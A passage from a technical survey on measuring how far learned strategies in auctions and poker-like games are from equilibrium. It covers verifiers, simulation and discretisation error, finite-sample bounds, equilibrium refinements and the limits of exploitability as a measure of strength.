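A bidder in a sealed-bid auction can choose a different bid for every value the item might have to it, so the supremum in the utility loss is over all functions from values to bids. In an auction with several stages, later bids can also depend on earlier bids and prices, and a small change in the first bid can alter everything that follows. A program can seldom calculate the expected payoff exactly, even for a single strategy, so it has to average the payoffs of simulated games.

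A verifier is meant to cover every kind of deviation, whereas a trained opponent gives only a lower bound on the loss. Pieroth and colleagues note that covering every deviation is NP-hard in general for auctions with private information, even if a constant error is allowed, so an efficient method for all cases probably does not exist. Verification is still manageable for games with few stages and simple bids.

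### Learning to bid with neural networks

Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks that map a bidder's information to a bid. The usual training method follows the derivative of each game's payoff, but this fails in auctions. In a first-price auction, the derivative with respect to the bid is −1 if the bidder wins, because the winner pays its bid, and 0 if the bidder loses. The average is never positive, so the network learns to bid zero.

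These derivatives miss the extra auctions that a higher bid would win. In the earlier two-bidder example, where the rival bids half its value, the expected payoff is 2b(v − b). Its derivative is 2v − 4b, which is positive for bids below v/2, but the average of the single-game derivatives is −2b. The missing part, 2(v − b), is the gain from winning auctions that the bidder would otherwise have narrowly lost.

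Bichler and colleagues therefore make random changes to the network's weights, measure the average payoff of each changed network over a large batch of auctions, and move the weights towards the changes that earned more. They prove that when all bidders share one network, training converges to an approximate local equilibrium of a restricted game in which everyone must use the same strategy. The proof does not establish whether one bidder could gain by deviating alone or by making a large change, so that requires a separate check.

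Kohring and colleagues smooth the auction instead. Each bidder receives a share of the item proportional to exp(b/λ), where b is the bid and λ controls the amount of smoothing, and pays the same share of the price. This removes the jump between losing and winning, so ordinary derivatives can be used. In a first-price auction for one item, a training step took 0.009 seconds, compared with 0.155 for the earlier method. Under regularity conditions, an ex ante ε-equilibrium of the smoothed auction is an equilibrium of the original auction to within ε plus an error proportional to λ.

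### Checking a single auction on a grid

To check a single-stage auction, Bichler and colleagues draw 4,096 values for a bidder and simulate 4,096 sets of rivals for each one. They try 1,024 equally spaced bids against each set, which makes about 17 billion simulated auctions. At each value, the highest average payoff minus the actual payoff estimates the interim loss, and the average over all values estimates the ex ante loss.

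Kohring and colleagues also search a grid of bids, but report the largest interim loss over all values and bidders. The table shows their results, averaged over five runs, for first-price auctions in which items are sold separately but at the same time.

| Training method | One item | Four items | Eight items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weight changes | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.127 |
| REINFORCE | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.331 |
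| Smoothed auction | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.034 |

With one item, a fine grid of bids causes almost no error. In the two-bidder example, a bid h away from the best one lowers the expected payoff by 2h². With 1,024 bids between 0 and 1, some bid is always within 0.0005 of the best, so the error is less than a millionth. The payoff of a single auction jumps when the bid passes the rival's, but averaging over the rival's possible values makes the expected payoff smooth.

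The check must also cover values between the grid points. If a bidder's value reveals nothing about its rivals, its expected payoff from a fixed bid rises in a straight line with its value. The best payoff over all bids is the highest of these lines at each value, so it is a convex curve. Between two neighbouring grid values, the curve therefore lies on or below the straight line joining its end points. Bosshard and colleagues use this property to get an upper bound, but Pieroth and Sandholm point out that the Bosshard analysis leaves out errors from sampling and from the search for the best bid.

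### The multi-stage verifier

Pieroth and colleagues built a verifier for games with several stages. It converts the responder's problem into a finite decision tree and then works backward, much like the exact best-response algorithm for poker:

1. Divide the range of each signal into cells and the range of each action into a grid. A signal is whatever the player observes at a stage, such as its value or an earlier price. The candidate deviations are step functions, which use the same action for every signal in a cell.
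2. Draw a starting state, such as all bidders' values, and sample the opponents' actions from their strategies. Continue the game once for each of the responder's grid actions, and branch in the same way at every later stage.
3. At the last stage, average the payoff of each action within each cell and choose the best one. Then move back a stage and compare the actions there, assuming that the responder will follow the choices already made for later stages.
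4. Average over the first-stage cells to estimate the best-response payoff. Subtract the average payoff of the player's actual strategy in a separate set of simulated games.

Step 2 tries every action, so each starting state provides a sample for every possible step function. The cells also help when players' values are related, because the simulated games in a cell already approximate the distribution of the rivals' values given the player's own, and the program does not need a formula for that distribution.

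The number of branches grows exponentially with the number of stages. With 64 actions per stage, one starting state leads to 4,096 finished games after two stages and 16.8 million after four. The paper's main text gives the standard setting as 64 grid steps and 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) starting states, although an appendix gives 2²³ starting states. Verification on a single graphics processor took about two minutes for a two-stage game and about five hours for a similar four-stage game. For the four-stage auctions, the appendix gives a grid of only 16 steps, which was needed to fit the tree into memory.

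### Simulation error and discretisation error

Using too few simulations makes the estimated loss too high. The verifier takes the highest average payoff as the value of the best action, so the estimate has the same upward bias as picking the best of several responders. With only one simulated game per cell, the verifier chooses the best bid in hindsight and so estimates the ex post loss. In the equilibrium of the two-bidder first-price auction, that estimate would be about 1/8, although the ex ante loss is zero.

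Finer cells therefore require more simulations. With 2²¹ starting states and 64 value cells, each cell gets about 33,000 states. If bidders at the second stage also see a price, divided into 64 steps, each cell has only about 512 simulated games for each first-stage bid. Replaying the chosen step function in new games would remove the upward bias, but the result would then be a lower bound, as with a trained opponent.

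A coarse grid has the opposite effect, because even the best step function may earn less than the true best response. Suppose both bidders in the two-bidder auction bid half their value, and the verifier divides values into four equal cells and allows only bids that are multiples of 1/4. The best step function bids 0 for values below 1/4, 1/4 for values up to 3/4, and 1/2 above that. It earns 5/32 (about 0.156), while the equilibrium strategy earns 1/6 (about 0.167), so the estimated loss is −1/96 (about −0.010). The error is proportional to the square of the cell width, so it falls to 0.0007 with 16 cells and 0.00004 with 64.

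Pieroth and colleagues observed both errors in a two-stage first-price auction with three bidders who played their known equilibrium strategies, so the exact loss was zero. The estimate was far too high with few simulations. With many simulations it became negative, but it moved closer to zero as the grid became finer. The two errors have opposite signs and can cancel, so an estimate near zero does not show that both are small.

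### The limit theorem

Pieroth and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes an upper bound in the limit, when the number of simulations goes to infinity first and the grid then becomes infinitely fine. With probability one, the limit is at least as large as the gain from any deterministic deviation that is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a fixed limit on how fast the action can change with the signal. The theorem has three main assumptions:

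- Signals and actions lie in bounded ranges.
- The opponents' strategies are Lipschitz continuous, as are the rules that turn past actions into signals and chance probabilities.
- The player's payoff is a continuous function of all actions.

Under these conditions, a fine enough step function approximates any Lipschitz strategy as closely as desired. Replacing the strategy with the step function changes the opponents' later signals only slightly, so their reactions and the final payoff also change only slightly. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it provides no error bound for a run with 64 grid steps.

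Pieroth and colleagues give an example to show why opponents must not react abruptly. A leader chooses a number, and a follower who sees it plays 1 if the number is exactly √2 and −1 otherwise. The leader's payoff equals the follower's action, so the leader's best response is √2, which earns 1. Because √2 is irrational, a grid with steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never contains it, and every grid action earns −1. A leader who always plays 1 therefore has a true loss of 2, but the verifier estimates it as zero, however fine the grid.

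Neural networks normally satisfy the condition on opponents' strategies. Auctions violate the continuity conditions, because a tiny increase in a bid can change who wins and hence what the bidders observe next, so Pieroth and Sandholm acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to them. The smoothed auction restores continuity, but for the original auctions, support for the verifier comes from tests with known equilibria.

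### Results for sequential auctions

Most of these tests use auctions that sell identical items one after another. Each auction has one more bidder than items, each bidder wants only one item, and the winner of each stage leaves. Values are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. With two items, equilibrium bidders in a first-price auction bid a third of their value in the first stage and half in the second. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, they bid half their value in the first stage and all of it in the second. In both formats, they bid less in the first stage because they can still win the second item.

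Pieroth and colleagues trained networks with REINFORCE and PPO for 10,000 iterations. The table shows averages over ten runs, first of the utility loss against opponents who play the known equilibrium, and then of the verifier's estimate of the loss against the learned strategies.

| Auction | Stages | REINFORCE: equilibrium opponents | REINFORCE: verifier | PPO: equilibrium opponents | PPO: verifier |
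|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| First-price | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| First-price | 4 | 0.0003 | −0.0005 | 0.0000 | −0.0016 |
| Second-price | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| Second-price | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | −0.0001 | 0.0020 |
| Second-price | 4 | 0.0002 | 0.0050 | 0.0000 | 0.0039 |

All the losses are small. A bidder's equilibrium payoff in the two-stage second-price auction is 0.25, so an estimate of 0.0020 is less than 1% of it. The value of −0.0001 against equilibrium opponents must be sampling noise, since no strategy earns more than a best response. The verifier's negative values come from the four-stage first-price auction, where the grid had only 16 steps. There, the learned strategy earned more than the best step function the verifier found, but its true loss could still be small and positive.

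Measuring loss against equilibrium opponents can miss serious faults, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. The verifier tests the learned profile itself but adds simulation and discretisation errors. Because the learned strategies here are close to equilibrium, the true losses against equilibrium and learned opponents are probably similar. If so, most of the difference between 0.0000 and 0.0039 in the last row is verifier error.

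### An asymmetric equilibrium

In the experiments above, all bidders shared one network. Pieroth and colleagues also ran the two-stage second-price auction with a separate network for each of the three bidders. REINFORCE and PPO then consistently converged to a profile in which the bidders behave differently, even though their situations are identical. In the first stage, two bidders bid more than in the symmetric equilibrium and the third bids less. In the second stage, everyone bids their full value.

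The low bidder wins less often but earns more when it wins, so the payoffs are almost equal, at 0.2476 for the low bidder and 0.2466 for each of the other two. The verifier estimated every bidder's loss at between 0.0005 and 0.0009, lower than for the symmetric strategies the same algorithms had learned in this auction. Pieroth and colleagues could not find this equilibrium in the earlier literature, so the evidence for it depends on the verifier's estimates. These support an approximate equilibrium but are not proof that an exact one exists nearby. In the first-price version, separate networks converged to roughly the symmetric equilibrium.

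### Other games and a hidden loss

The verifier's estimates were higher in some settings. In one contest, four players exert costly effort in two semi-finals, and the winners compete for a prize in a final. When the players had related information about the prize and the finalists saw each other's information, the estimated loss was 0.0330 for REINFORCE and 0.0167 for PPO. For most other versions of the contest, the estimates were below 0.01.

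A grid can underestimate a loss, as it does in the pricing game where one firm sees the other's price. The second firm's strategy has a loss of 0.0337 against an equilibrium leader, but its estimated loss against the learned leader was −0.0129, even with 128 grid steps. The second firm wins ties, so its best response is usually to match the leader's price exactly. A step function must charge one price for all leader prices in a cell, so it often charges less than necessary.

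This could explain much of the difference between the two figures. If the price steps are 1/128 wide and demand is about nine units, charging half a step too little lowers profit by roughly 0.035. With related costs, the estimates for the second firm were as low as −0.0863. Such estimates reflect the grid more than the learned strategy, and cannot show that the strategy is close to a best response.

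### Error bounds for a finite sample

For single-stage auctions, Pieroth and Sandholm derive margins of error that hold for a finite number of samples and account for the jumps in payoffs. Their method takes sampled values and bids, finds the largest average gain over a finite grid of alternative bids, and adds a margin for sampling error and the gaps between grid points. With high probability, the sum is an upper bound on the true loss. Earlier sample-based guarantees covered only bidders who bid their true values.

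The margin for the grid depends on how many jumps lie close together. Suppose there are N sampled sets of rival bids. Raising a bid by a small amount w changes the winner only in samples where the highest rival bid lies between the old bid and the new one. If this happens in at most k samples, the average payoff changes by at most about w + 2k/N. Jumps are called dispersed when few of them lie close together.

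Rival bids therefore must not bunch together. If the density of values is at most κ and bids rise with value at a rate of at least s, the density of bids is at most κ/s. For example, bidding half of a uniform value doubles the density. The proofs require bidding strategies that change neither too fast nor too slowly with the value. Known equilibrium strategies often satisfy this, but a strategy that assigns the same bid to many values does not. Such strategies can arise when there is a minimum price or bidders have limited budgets.

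If values are independent, the bound covers the interim loss at every value. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√N, but its constants are large. For a first-price auction with two bidders, the paper's formulas give a margin above 0.17 for a million samples at 95% confidence, even with an extremely fine grid and the most favourable complexity term. With uniform values, this is more than a bidder's equilibrium payoff of 1/6. A margin of 0.01 would require about 400 million samples. The grid checks described earlier give much smaller losses, but without a guarantee.

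Auctions with related values are harder because a bidder's information changes what the bidder should expect from rivals, and no two samples contain the same information. Pieroth and Sandholm group similar observations into segments and look for the best constant bid in each. This adds an error that depends on how much the conditional distributions differ within a segment. Narrower segments reduce this error but contain fewer samples. The bound covers only the ex ante loss, so poorly estimated segments have little effect if observations rarely fall in them.

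The distributions in this comparison cover both the bidder's own true value and its rivals' information. If a bidder knows its value exactly, any two different observations give distributions that do not overlap, so the error term reaches its maximum and the bound is useless. The bound can be informative when observations are noisy, as when firms estimate how much oil a field holds before bidding for it. Because a bidder's payoff changes smoothly with its own value, a version of the bound that treats this value separately might avoid the problem.

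Combinatorial auctions, in which bidders can bid on bundles of items, require far more samples. With l items there are 2ˡ possible bundles, and the complexity term in the bound grows in proportion to l × 2ˡ, which is 10,240 for ten items. The bound on the number of nearby jumps also grows exponentially. Pieroth and Sandholm suggest that auctions with more structure, such as those where the items are substitutes, might allow bounds that grow only polynomially.

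## Small loss and distance from equilibrium strategies

A profile's utility losses can be close to zero even when its strategies are not close to equilibrium strategies. This matters to an economist who wants to predict bids, but not to someone who only asks how much a player could gain by deviating. In the earlier auction where both bidders bid 0.4 times their value instead of half, each bidder's loss was only 1/150, but the seller's average revenue was 20% lower than in equilibrium, 4/15 instead of 1/3.

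### Close strategies have a small loss

The reverse conclusion is safe in finite games: strategies close to an equilibrium have a small loss. Duan, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?*, prove a bound for games in which every player chooses once and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For any two profiles π and π′, the largest utility losses differ by at most

2 Σᵢ Σₐ |πᵢ(a) − πᵢ′(a)|.

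If π′ is an equilibrium, its loss is zero, so this is an upper bound on the loss of π. The factor of 2 is there because the loss is the difference between two expected payoffs, and a small change in the probabilities can shift each only slightly. For example, if two players each move 1% of their probability from one action to another, the double sum is 0.04, and each player's loss is at most 0.08.

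In a game with several moves, the effects of changing the strategies at each decision add up. If a game has at most k decisions and the players shift at most a fraction δ of their probability to other actions at each one, the sequence of play changes with probability at most kδ, so no player's loss can rise by more than 2kδ times the payoff range.

These bounds compare the probabilities of actions and ignore how close the actions are to each other. By this measure, a bidder who always bids 0.49 is as far from one who always bids 0.50 as from one who always bids 0. Similar bids can have very different results, as 0.49 and 0.50 do when a rival always bids 0.495. Small errors in a bid cause little loss only when the rivals' bids are spread out enough that the errors rarely change who wins.

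A small change in the payoffs can also move the equilibrium a long way while barely changing a profile's loss. In an example by Duan and colleagues, player one chooses L or R, and player two always does best by choosing U. Against U, L pays player one 0.5 and R pays 0.5 − ε, so player one chooses L in the only equilibrium. If the payoff from R rises by 2ε, player one chooses R in the only equilibrium. The equilibrium strategy has moved as far as it can, but the old profile has a loss of only ε in the new game. When payoffs are estimates, a small loss is therefore a more realistic aim than the exact equilibrium strategy.

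### Small losses far from equilibrium

In a simpler example, a player chooses once between action A, which always gives a utility of 1, and action B, which always gives 1 − ε. The only equilibrium strategy is to always play A. Always playing B has a loss of ε, which can be arbitrarily small, but no strategy is further from the equilibrium.

A player who chooses B with probability q has a loss of qε. If ε is 0.001, a player with a loss of 0.0005 still chooses B half of the time, and only a loss below 0.00001 means that the player chooses B less than 1% of the time. Whether a loss is small enough therefore depends on the payoff differences in the game.

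In a fixed finite game, strategies approach the set of equilibria as their losses shrink to zero. The loss varies continuously with the strategies and is zero only at an equilibrium, so it has a positive minimum among all profiles at least a given distance from every equilibrium. However, this minimum may be tiny, and researchers seldom know its value.

### The flat optimum in a first-price auction

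In auctions, a small loss is weak evidence that bids are close to equilibrium, because the expected payoff barely changes around the best bid. If the rival in the two-bidder first-price auction plays the equilibrium strategy of bidding half its value, a bid that misses the best one by h lowers the expected payoff by only 2h². A bidder with value v who bids (1/2 − d)v misses by dv and so loses 2d²v². The average of v² is 1/3, so the ex ante loss is 2d²/3.

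| Underbid | d | Ex ante loss | Share of equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.0067 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0017 | 1% |
| 2% | 0.01 | 0.00007 | 0.04% |

Because the loss depends on the square of the error, reducing the loss a hundredfold brings the bids only ten times closer to equilibrium.

Pieroth and colleagues point out that strategies with a low loss can be arbitrarily far from equilibrium, so they also report a strategy error wherever they know an equilibrium. This error is the root mean squared difference between the learned and equilibrium bids. In the one-stage first-price auction, it was 0.0060 for REINFORCE and 0.0047 for PPO, while both had a loss of 0.0001 against an equilibrium opponent. These figures fit the formula above, which gives a loss of twice the squared strategy error, or about 0.00007 for REINFORCE and 0.00004 for PPO.

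Close to equilibrium, the strategy error is also easier to measure. Over ten runs, REINFORCE's loss in this auction had a standard deviation of 0.0002, twice its average, whereas the standard deviation of its strategy error was a sixth of the average. PPO had a smaller strategy error than REINFORCE in all six of the standard first- and second-price auctions. The losses are too noisy to show this difference, and in the one-stage second-price auction PPO's loss was slightly higher than REINFORCE's.

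The strategy error also has a weakness, because a profile far from the known equilibrium may be close to another one. In a second-price auction for one item, the usual equilibrium is for everyone to bid their value. In another equilibrium, one bidder bids the highest possible value and all the others bid zero. The strategy error of this second profile relative to the usual equilibrium would be large, although no bidder could gain by deviating.

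### Error bounds in zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions have a stronger guarantee. Mordukhovich, Peña and Roshchina (2010), in *Applying Metric Regularity to Compute a Condition Measure of a Smoothing Algorithm*, study a constant κ that Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm had introduced to analyse the speed of an equilibrium-finding algorithm. Every profile satisfies

distance to the nearest equilibrium ≤ κ × NashConv.

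The distance is the Euclidean distance between the lists of action probabilities, and κ depends only on the game. Halving NashConv therefore halves the greatest possible distance, whereas in the auction it would reduce the error by only about 30%.

The difference comes from the shape of the loss. In these games NashConv is piecewise linear, like the V-shaped |x| + |y| of matching pennies. Its kinks make it awkward to minimise, but they also mean that the loss rises at a positive slope as soon as the strategies leave the set of equilibria. The auction's loss curve, by contrast, is flat at its lowest point. In matching pennies, κ is 1/√2, so a NashConv of 0.01 puts the strategies within about 0.007 of equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to games with several moves if the strategies are written in sequence form.

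Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm proved that κ is always finite, but their proof gives no value for it. Mordukhovich and colleagues derive an exact formula, which amounts to finding how fast the best small change to each non-equilibrium profile reduces NashConv, then dividing one by the slowest of these rates. They warn that evaluating such constants can be as hard as solving the original problem.

The constant can be very large even in a small game. *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2024) gives an example with three actions per player. Player one pays player two γ if both choose action 1, 2γ if both choose action 2, and 1 if both choose action 3. If they choose different actions, neither pays.

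Let γ be 0.001. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses action 1 about two thirds of the time, action 2 about one third, and action 3 less than once in a thousand rounds. Suppose instead that player one always chooses action 1 and player two always chooses action 3. Player one pays nothing, so it cannot improve. Player two could earn only 0.001 by switching to action 1. NashConv is therefore 0.001, even though player two always plays an action it should almost never play. The distance from equilibrium is about 1.3, so κ is at least 1,300, and κ grows without limit as γ approaches zero.

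The loss looks small here compared with payoffs that range from 0 to 1. But the large payment hardly ever occurs between good players, because player one can easily avoid action 3. In equilibrium, player two earns about 0.0007 per round, which is less than the NashConv of the bad profile. Comparing the loss with the amounts at stake in equilibrium would have given some warning that the profile was bad.

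Anagnostides and Sandholm also show that small random changes to the payoffs usually eliminate extreme constants. If they add a small independent random error with standard deviation σ to every payoff, then with high probability κ is at most a polynomial in the numbers of actions and 1/σ. This is reassuring for games of moderate size whose payoffs are rough estimates. It helps little in poker, where the rules fix the payoffs exactly. A payoff table for Leduc poker would also need a row for each of more than 10¹⁴⁰ complete plans, so a bound polynomial in that number would be too large to be useful.

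### Games outside the zero-sum case

Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, distinguish profiles that are almost at equilibrium, which have small loss, from profiles that are near an equilibrium. They compare the first kind to a physical system that is slightly off balance, where the net force may be very small but the resting position may be far away.

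In two-player games, including those that are not zero-sum, a small enough loss provably guarantees any desired closeness to an equilibrium, and the required loss is at worst exponentially small in the size of the game's description. With more players, even a far smaller loss may not be enough. Some four-player games have a single equilibrium and a profile with doubly exponentially small loss in which one player always chooses an action that it never chooses in equilibrium. With three players, the distance can be almost as large.

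The construction relies on repeated squaring:

1. With three or more players, a payoff can depend on the product of two other players' probabilities. A game can therefore force one equilibrium probability to be proportional to the square of another.
2. Starting from 1/2 and squaring m times gives t = 1/2^(2ᵐ). Ten squarings already make t about 10⁻³⁰⁸, while the game stays fairly small.
3. In equilibrium, player one chooses two particular actions with probabilities proportional to t and 2t.
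4. A fourth player guesses between these two actions and earns 1 if player one has chosen the one it guessed. In equilibrium it always guesses the likelier action. Always guessing the other one would cost it less than t.

This gap makes it harder to approximate an actual equilibrium than to find a profile with a small loss. Etessami and Yannakakis show that, in three-player games, estimating a single equilibrium probability to within any constant below 1/2 is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which is to decide whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ is at most k for given whole numbers d₁, …, dₙ and k. This is difficult because the sum can be extremely close to k. When they wrote, researchers had been trying since the 1970s to show that the problem is even in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Etessami and Yannakakis turn each such sum into a game with one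 equilibrium, in which a certain action has a probability of almost 1 if the sum exceeds k and 0 if it is below k. Even a rough estimate of that probability would therefore show whether the sum is above or below k, but a profile with a small loss might not.

Etessami, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium*, call an epsilon-Nash equilibrium a "bad proxy" for an exact one in such games. The examples were designed to encode arithmetic, so they do not show how often the problem arises in poker or auctions. Still, when a multiplayer game's equilibria are unknown, a small NashConv is evidence about the players' incentives, but conclusions about how equilibrium players behave need further support.

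### Mistakes in situations that never arise

Even a strategy with zero loss can include a bad action in a situation that is never reached. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2. If it enters, the incumbent can either share the market, in which case both earn 1, or start a price war, in which case both lose 1. Suppose the firm stays out and the incumbent plans to start a price war if it enters. The firm would lose 1 by entering, so it has nothing to gain by changing its strategy. The incumbent earns 2 whatever it plans, because the firm stays out. Both losses are therefore zero, and the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the firm did enter, starting the price war would leave the incumbent 2 worse off than sharing the market.

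More of these errors are visible in a zero-sum game, because one player's mistake is the other's gain. Suppose player one can play safe, which pays 0, or make a move that should be a blunder. Player two then chooses one of three replies. The table shows NashConv when player one plays safe.

| Player two's planned reply to the blunder | Player one's payoff after it | NashConv |
|---|---|---|
| Punish it fully | −10 | 0 |
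| Punish it lightly | −1 | 0 |
| Reward it | +1 | 1 |

If player two plans to reward the blunder, player one's best response is to make that move on purpose, so the error shows up in the loss. If player two plans to punish the blunder only lightly, player one still has no reason to make it, so NashConv is zero, just as it is when player two plans the correct reply. But against someone who blunders by accident, player two wins 9 less than it would with the correct reply.

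A strategy can also contain mistakes in situations that the player's own earlier choices rule out. In the Kuhn poker equilibrium where player one bets every King, the strategy still needs a rule for facing a bet after checking a King. That rule could be to fold, although no hand beats a King. The opponent cannot exploit this mistake because player one never checks a King. A sequence-form strategy does not distinguish folding from calling here, since both sequences have probability zero. But the rule would matter to a student who copied the strategy imperfectly and sometimes checked a King.

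### Subgame perfection and trembling hands

Game theorists have proposed stricter versions of Nash equilibrium, called refinements, to exclude such behaviour. Subgame perfection requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, a part of the game that starts from a situation all players can identify. In the market example, the incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame, so the incumbent must share the market if the firm enters, and the firm therefore enters.

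Subgame perfection is a much weaker condition when information is hidden, because a subgame cannot begin inside an information set that contains several histories. In Kuhn poker, neither player learns the other's card before the betting ends, so the only subgame is the whole game. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) credits Reinhard Selten with making clear that even subgame perfection is not strict enough for games with several moves.

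 Selten's own remedy was trembling-hand perfection, in which every player allows for the possibility that others make mistakes.

Etessami and colleagues define a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium as the limit of a sequence of strategy profiles. In each profile, every strategy has a positive probability, and any strategy with a probability above some small number η is a best response. The number η shrinks to zero along the sequence. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium, and all of them are Nash equilibria.

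In the blunder example, player one now blunders with some small probability. Full punishment is then player two's only best response, so player two chooses the lighter punishment with probability at most η, and it disappears in the limit. The threat of a price war disappears for the same reason.

In games with several moves, the result depends on where the mistakes occur. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) compares several versions:

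- In a normal-form perfect equilibrium, players make mistakes in choosing a complete plan for the game.
- In an extensive-form perfect equilibrium, they can make a separate mistake at each information set.
- In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, players allow for others' mistakes but do not anticipate their own future ones.

Proper equilibria also require that mistakes that lose more utility be much less likely than mistakes that lose less. This matters when information is hidden. If an opponent makes a bet that no good player would make, the right reply depends on which hands are most likely to lead to that mistake, and Nash equilibrium does not determine which those are. The choice of refinement remains open. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) argues that the existing refinements have limitations in such games and proposes another.

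Computers can find all three kinds of perfect equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games in polynomial time. Farina and Gatti (2016), in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games*, use linear programming to find the extensive-form version. They note that their method also suits physical settings in which players cannot control their moves perfectly. Etessami and colleagues point out that, for games with three or more players given as payoff tables, a Nash equilibrium is easy to verify but a trembling-hand perfect one is NP-hard to verify. They also know of no natural counterpart to the epsilon-Nash equilibrium that would measure how close a profile comes to satisfying trembling-hand perfection.

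Refinements are useful even when no probability is exactly zero, because an approximate equilibrium may reach some information sets so rarely that bad play there hardly affects its loss. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, adapted a fast equilibrium-finding method to games in which players make small mistakes. The resulting strategies were much stronger at rarely reached information sets, and the method kept the overall convergence rate of fast algorithms for Nash equilibrium. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) suggests that refinements could help even superhuman programs take more advantage of opponents' mistakes.

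### Measuring the loss at each information set

A more direct check is to measure the loss separately at each information set. This local loss is the most a player could gain by changing its strategy from that point on, once play has reached it. In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium opponent who bets after the player checks a King must be bluffing with the Jack. Calling wins two chips and folding loses one, so folding has a local loss of three chips, although the ex ante loss is zero.

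As with the interim loss of a single type, a local loss is at most the ex ante loss divided by the probability of reaching the information set. If the ex ante loss is 0.001 chips and play reaches the information set once in 10,000 hands, the local loss is at most 10 chips. This bound is uninformative in Kuhn poker, where no decision can change the result by more than 4 chips.

If the opponents' strategies never lead to an information set, the probabilities of the hidden histories there are undefined, and computing the local loss requires an assumption about the opponents' mistakes. One option is to mix a little random play into their strategies. If player one blunders 1% of the time in the earlier example, replying with too light a punishment has a local loss of 9 and an ex ante loss of 0.09. With hidden cards, the local loss can depend on which mistakes are assumed, so a report of local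 losses should state the assumption.

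## Small loss and strength against real opponents

In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy's exploitability limits how much it can lose to any opponent, but it does not measure how much the strategy wins from weaker players or how hard its worst opponent is to find. In games with more players or partly shared interests, even that limit no longer holds.

### Why match results are not enough

A match against one opponent can make a weak strategy look much better than it is. Timbers and colleagues played their actor-critic learner (A2C) against a strategy from 1,000 iterations of CFR+ in Leduc poker, and A2C lost 0.72 per game. A2C's NashConv was 4.78, so best responses would have won 2.39 per game, averaged over the two seats. The CFR+ strategy won only 30% of that, although its exploitability was about 0.00001. An equilibrium strategy limits how much its player can lose but is not designed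 to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. In Liar's Dice, CFR+ won more than 80% of what a best response would have won from A2C, so no fixed rule converts a match result into exploitability.

Match results can also form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Li and colleagues therefore rank their game-playing programs with AlphaRank and Soft Condorcet Optimization, two methods that allow for cycles. Even these rankings depend on which programs take part.

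Programs that look equal in direct play can differ widely in robustness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that closely matched agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison used only one training run per defence.

### Exploitability as a predictor of results

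Low exploitability is a poor predictor of who wins a tournament. *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* (Davis, Burch and Bowling, 2014) describes an experiment in which Kevin Waugh played a pool of Leduc poker strategies against each other. The correlation between exploitability and rank was only 0.15 when he ranked the strategies by average winnings, and 0.30 when he repeatedly eliminated the strategy with the worst results.

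The strategies in Waugh's pool were equilibria of simplified versions of Leduc poker. For these strategies, Waugh found a much better predictor, which he called domination value. It is the most a strategy loses to any equilibrium strategy of the full game. *Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation* (Davis, 2015) reports that its correlations with the two rankings were 0.84 and 0.87. However, calculating domination value is at least as hard as solving the full game.

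Minimising exploitability can make a strategy do worse in matches. The CFR-BR algorithm trains against best responses from the full game to find the least exploitable strategy representable in a simplified game. In limit hold'em, its strategy lost to the ordinary CFR solution of the same simplified game, and lost more than that solution did against an equilibrium of a larger simplified game. Davis suggests that CFR-BR becomes too cautious because it gives up bets that would profit against most opponents to limit its losses against a perfect one.

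Exploitability also doesn't measure how easily an opponent can find the worst case. In limit hold'em, a player that always raises is almost five times as exploitable as one that always folds. But practically anyone can win the maximum from the player that always folds, while winning the maximum from the one that always raises requires choosing the right actions for each hand. For the same reason, a strong chess program with one losing line can be as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

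### Opponents with limited power

Davis and colleagues propose testing a strategy against opponents that try to exploit it but have limited power to do so. A response function f takes player one's strategy π₁ and returns a strategy f(π₁) for player two. The score of π₁ is then u₁(π₁, f(π₁)). They call f a "pretty-good response" if

u₂(π₁, f(π₁)) ≥ u₂(π₁, f(π₁′)) for all π₁ and π₁′.

The responder therefore never does better by mistaking player one's strategy for another. So in a zero-sum game, the score is the least player one can expect against an opponent who uses f, even if that opponent misjudges π₁.

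Davis shows that a pretty-good response is always the best reply from some fixed set of strategies. If the set contains one strategy, the score is an ordinary match result. If it contains every strategy, the score is the worst-case payoff, which determines exploitability. Sets between these extremes represent opponents with some ability to adapt.

For example, suppose a responder in rock-paper-scissors can play only rock or paper. Always playing the same move has an exploitability of 1, whichever move it is. Against this responder, though, always playing paper draws, while always playing rock or always playing scissors loses every round. Uniform play breaks even. The best strategy against this responder plays paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, and wins 1/3 per round, but it would lose 2/3 per round to an opponent who could also play scissors.

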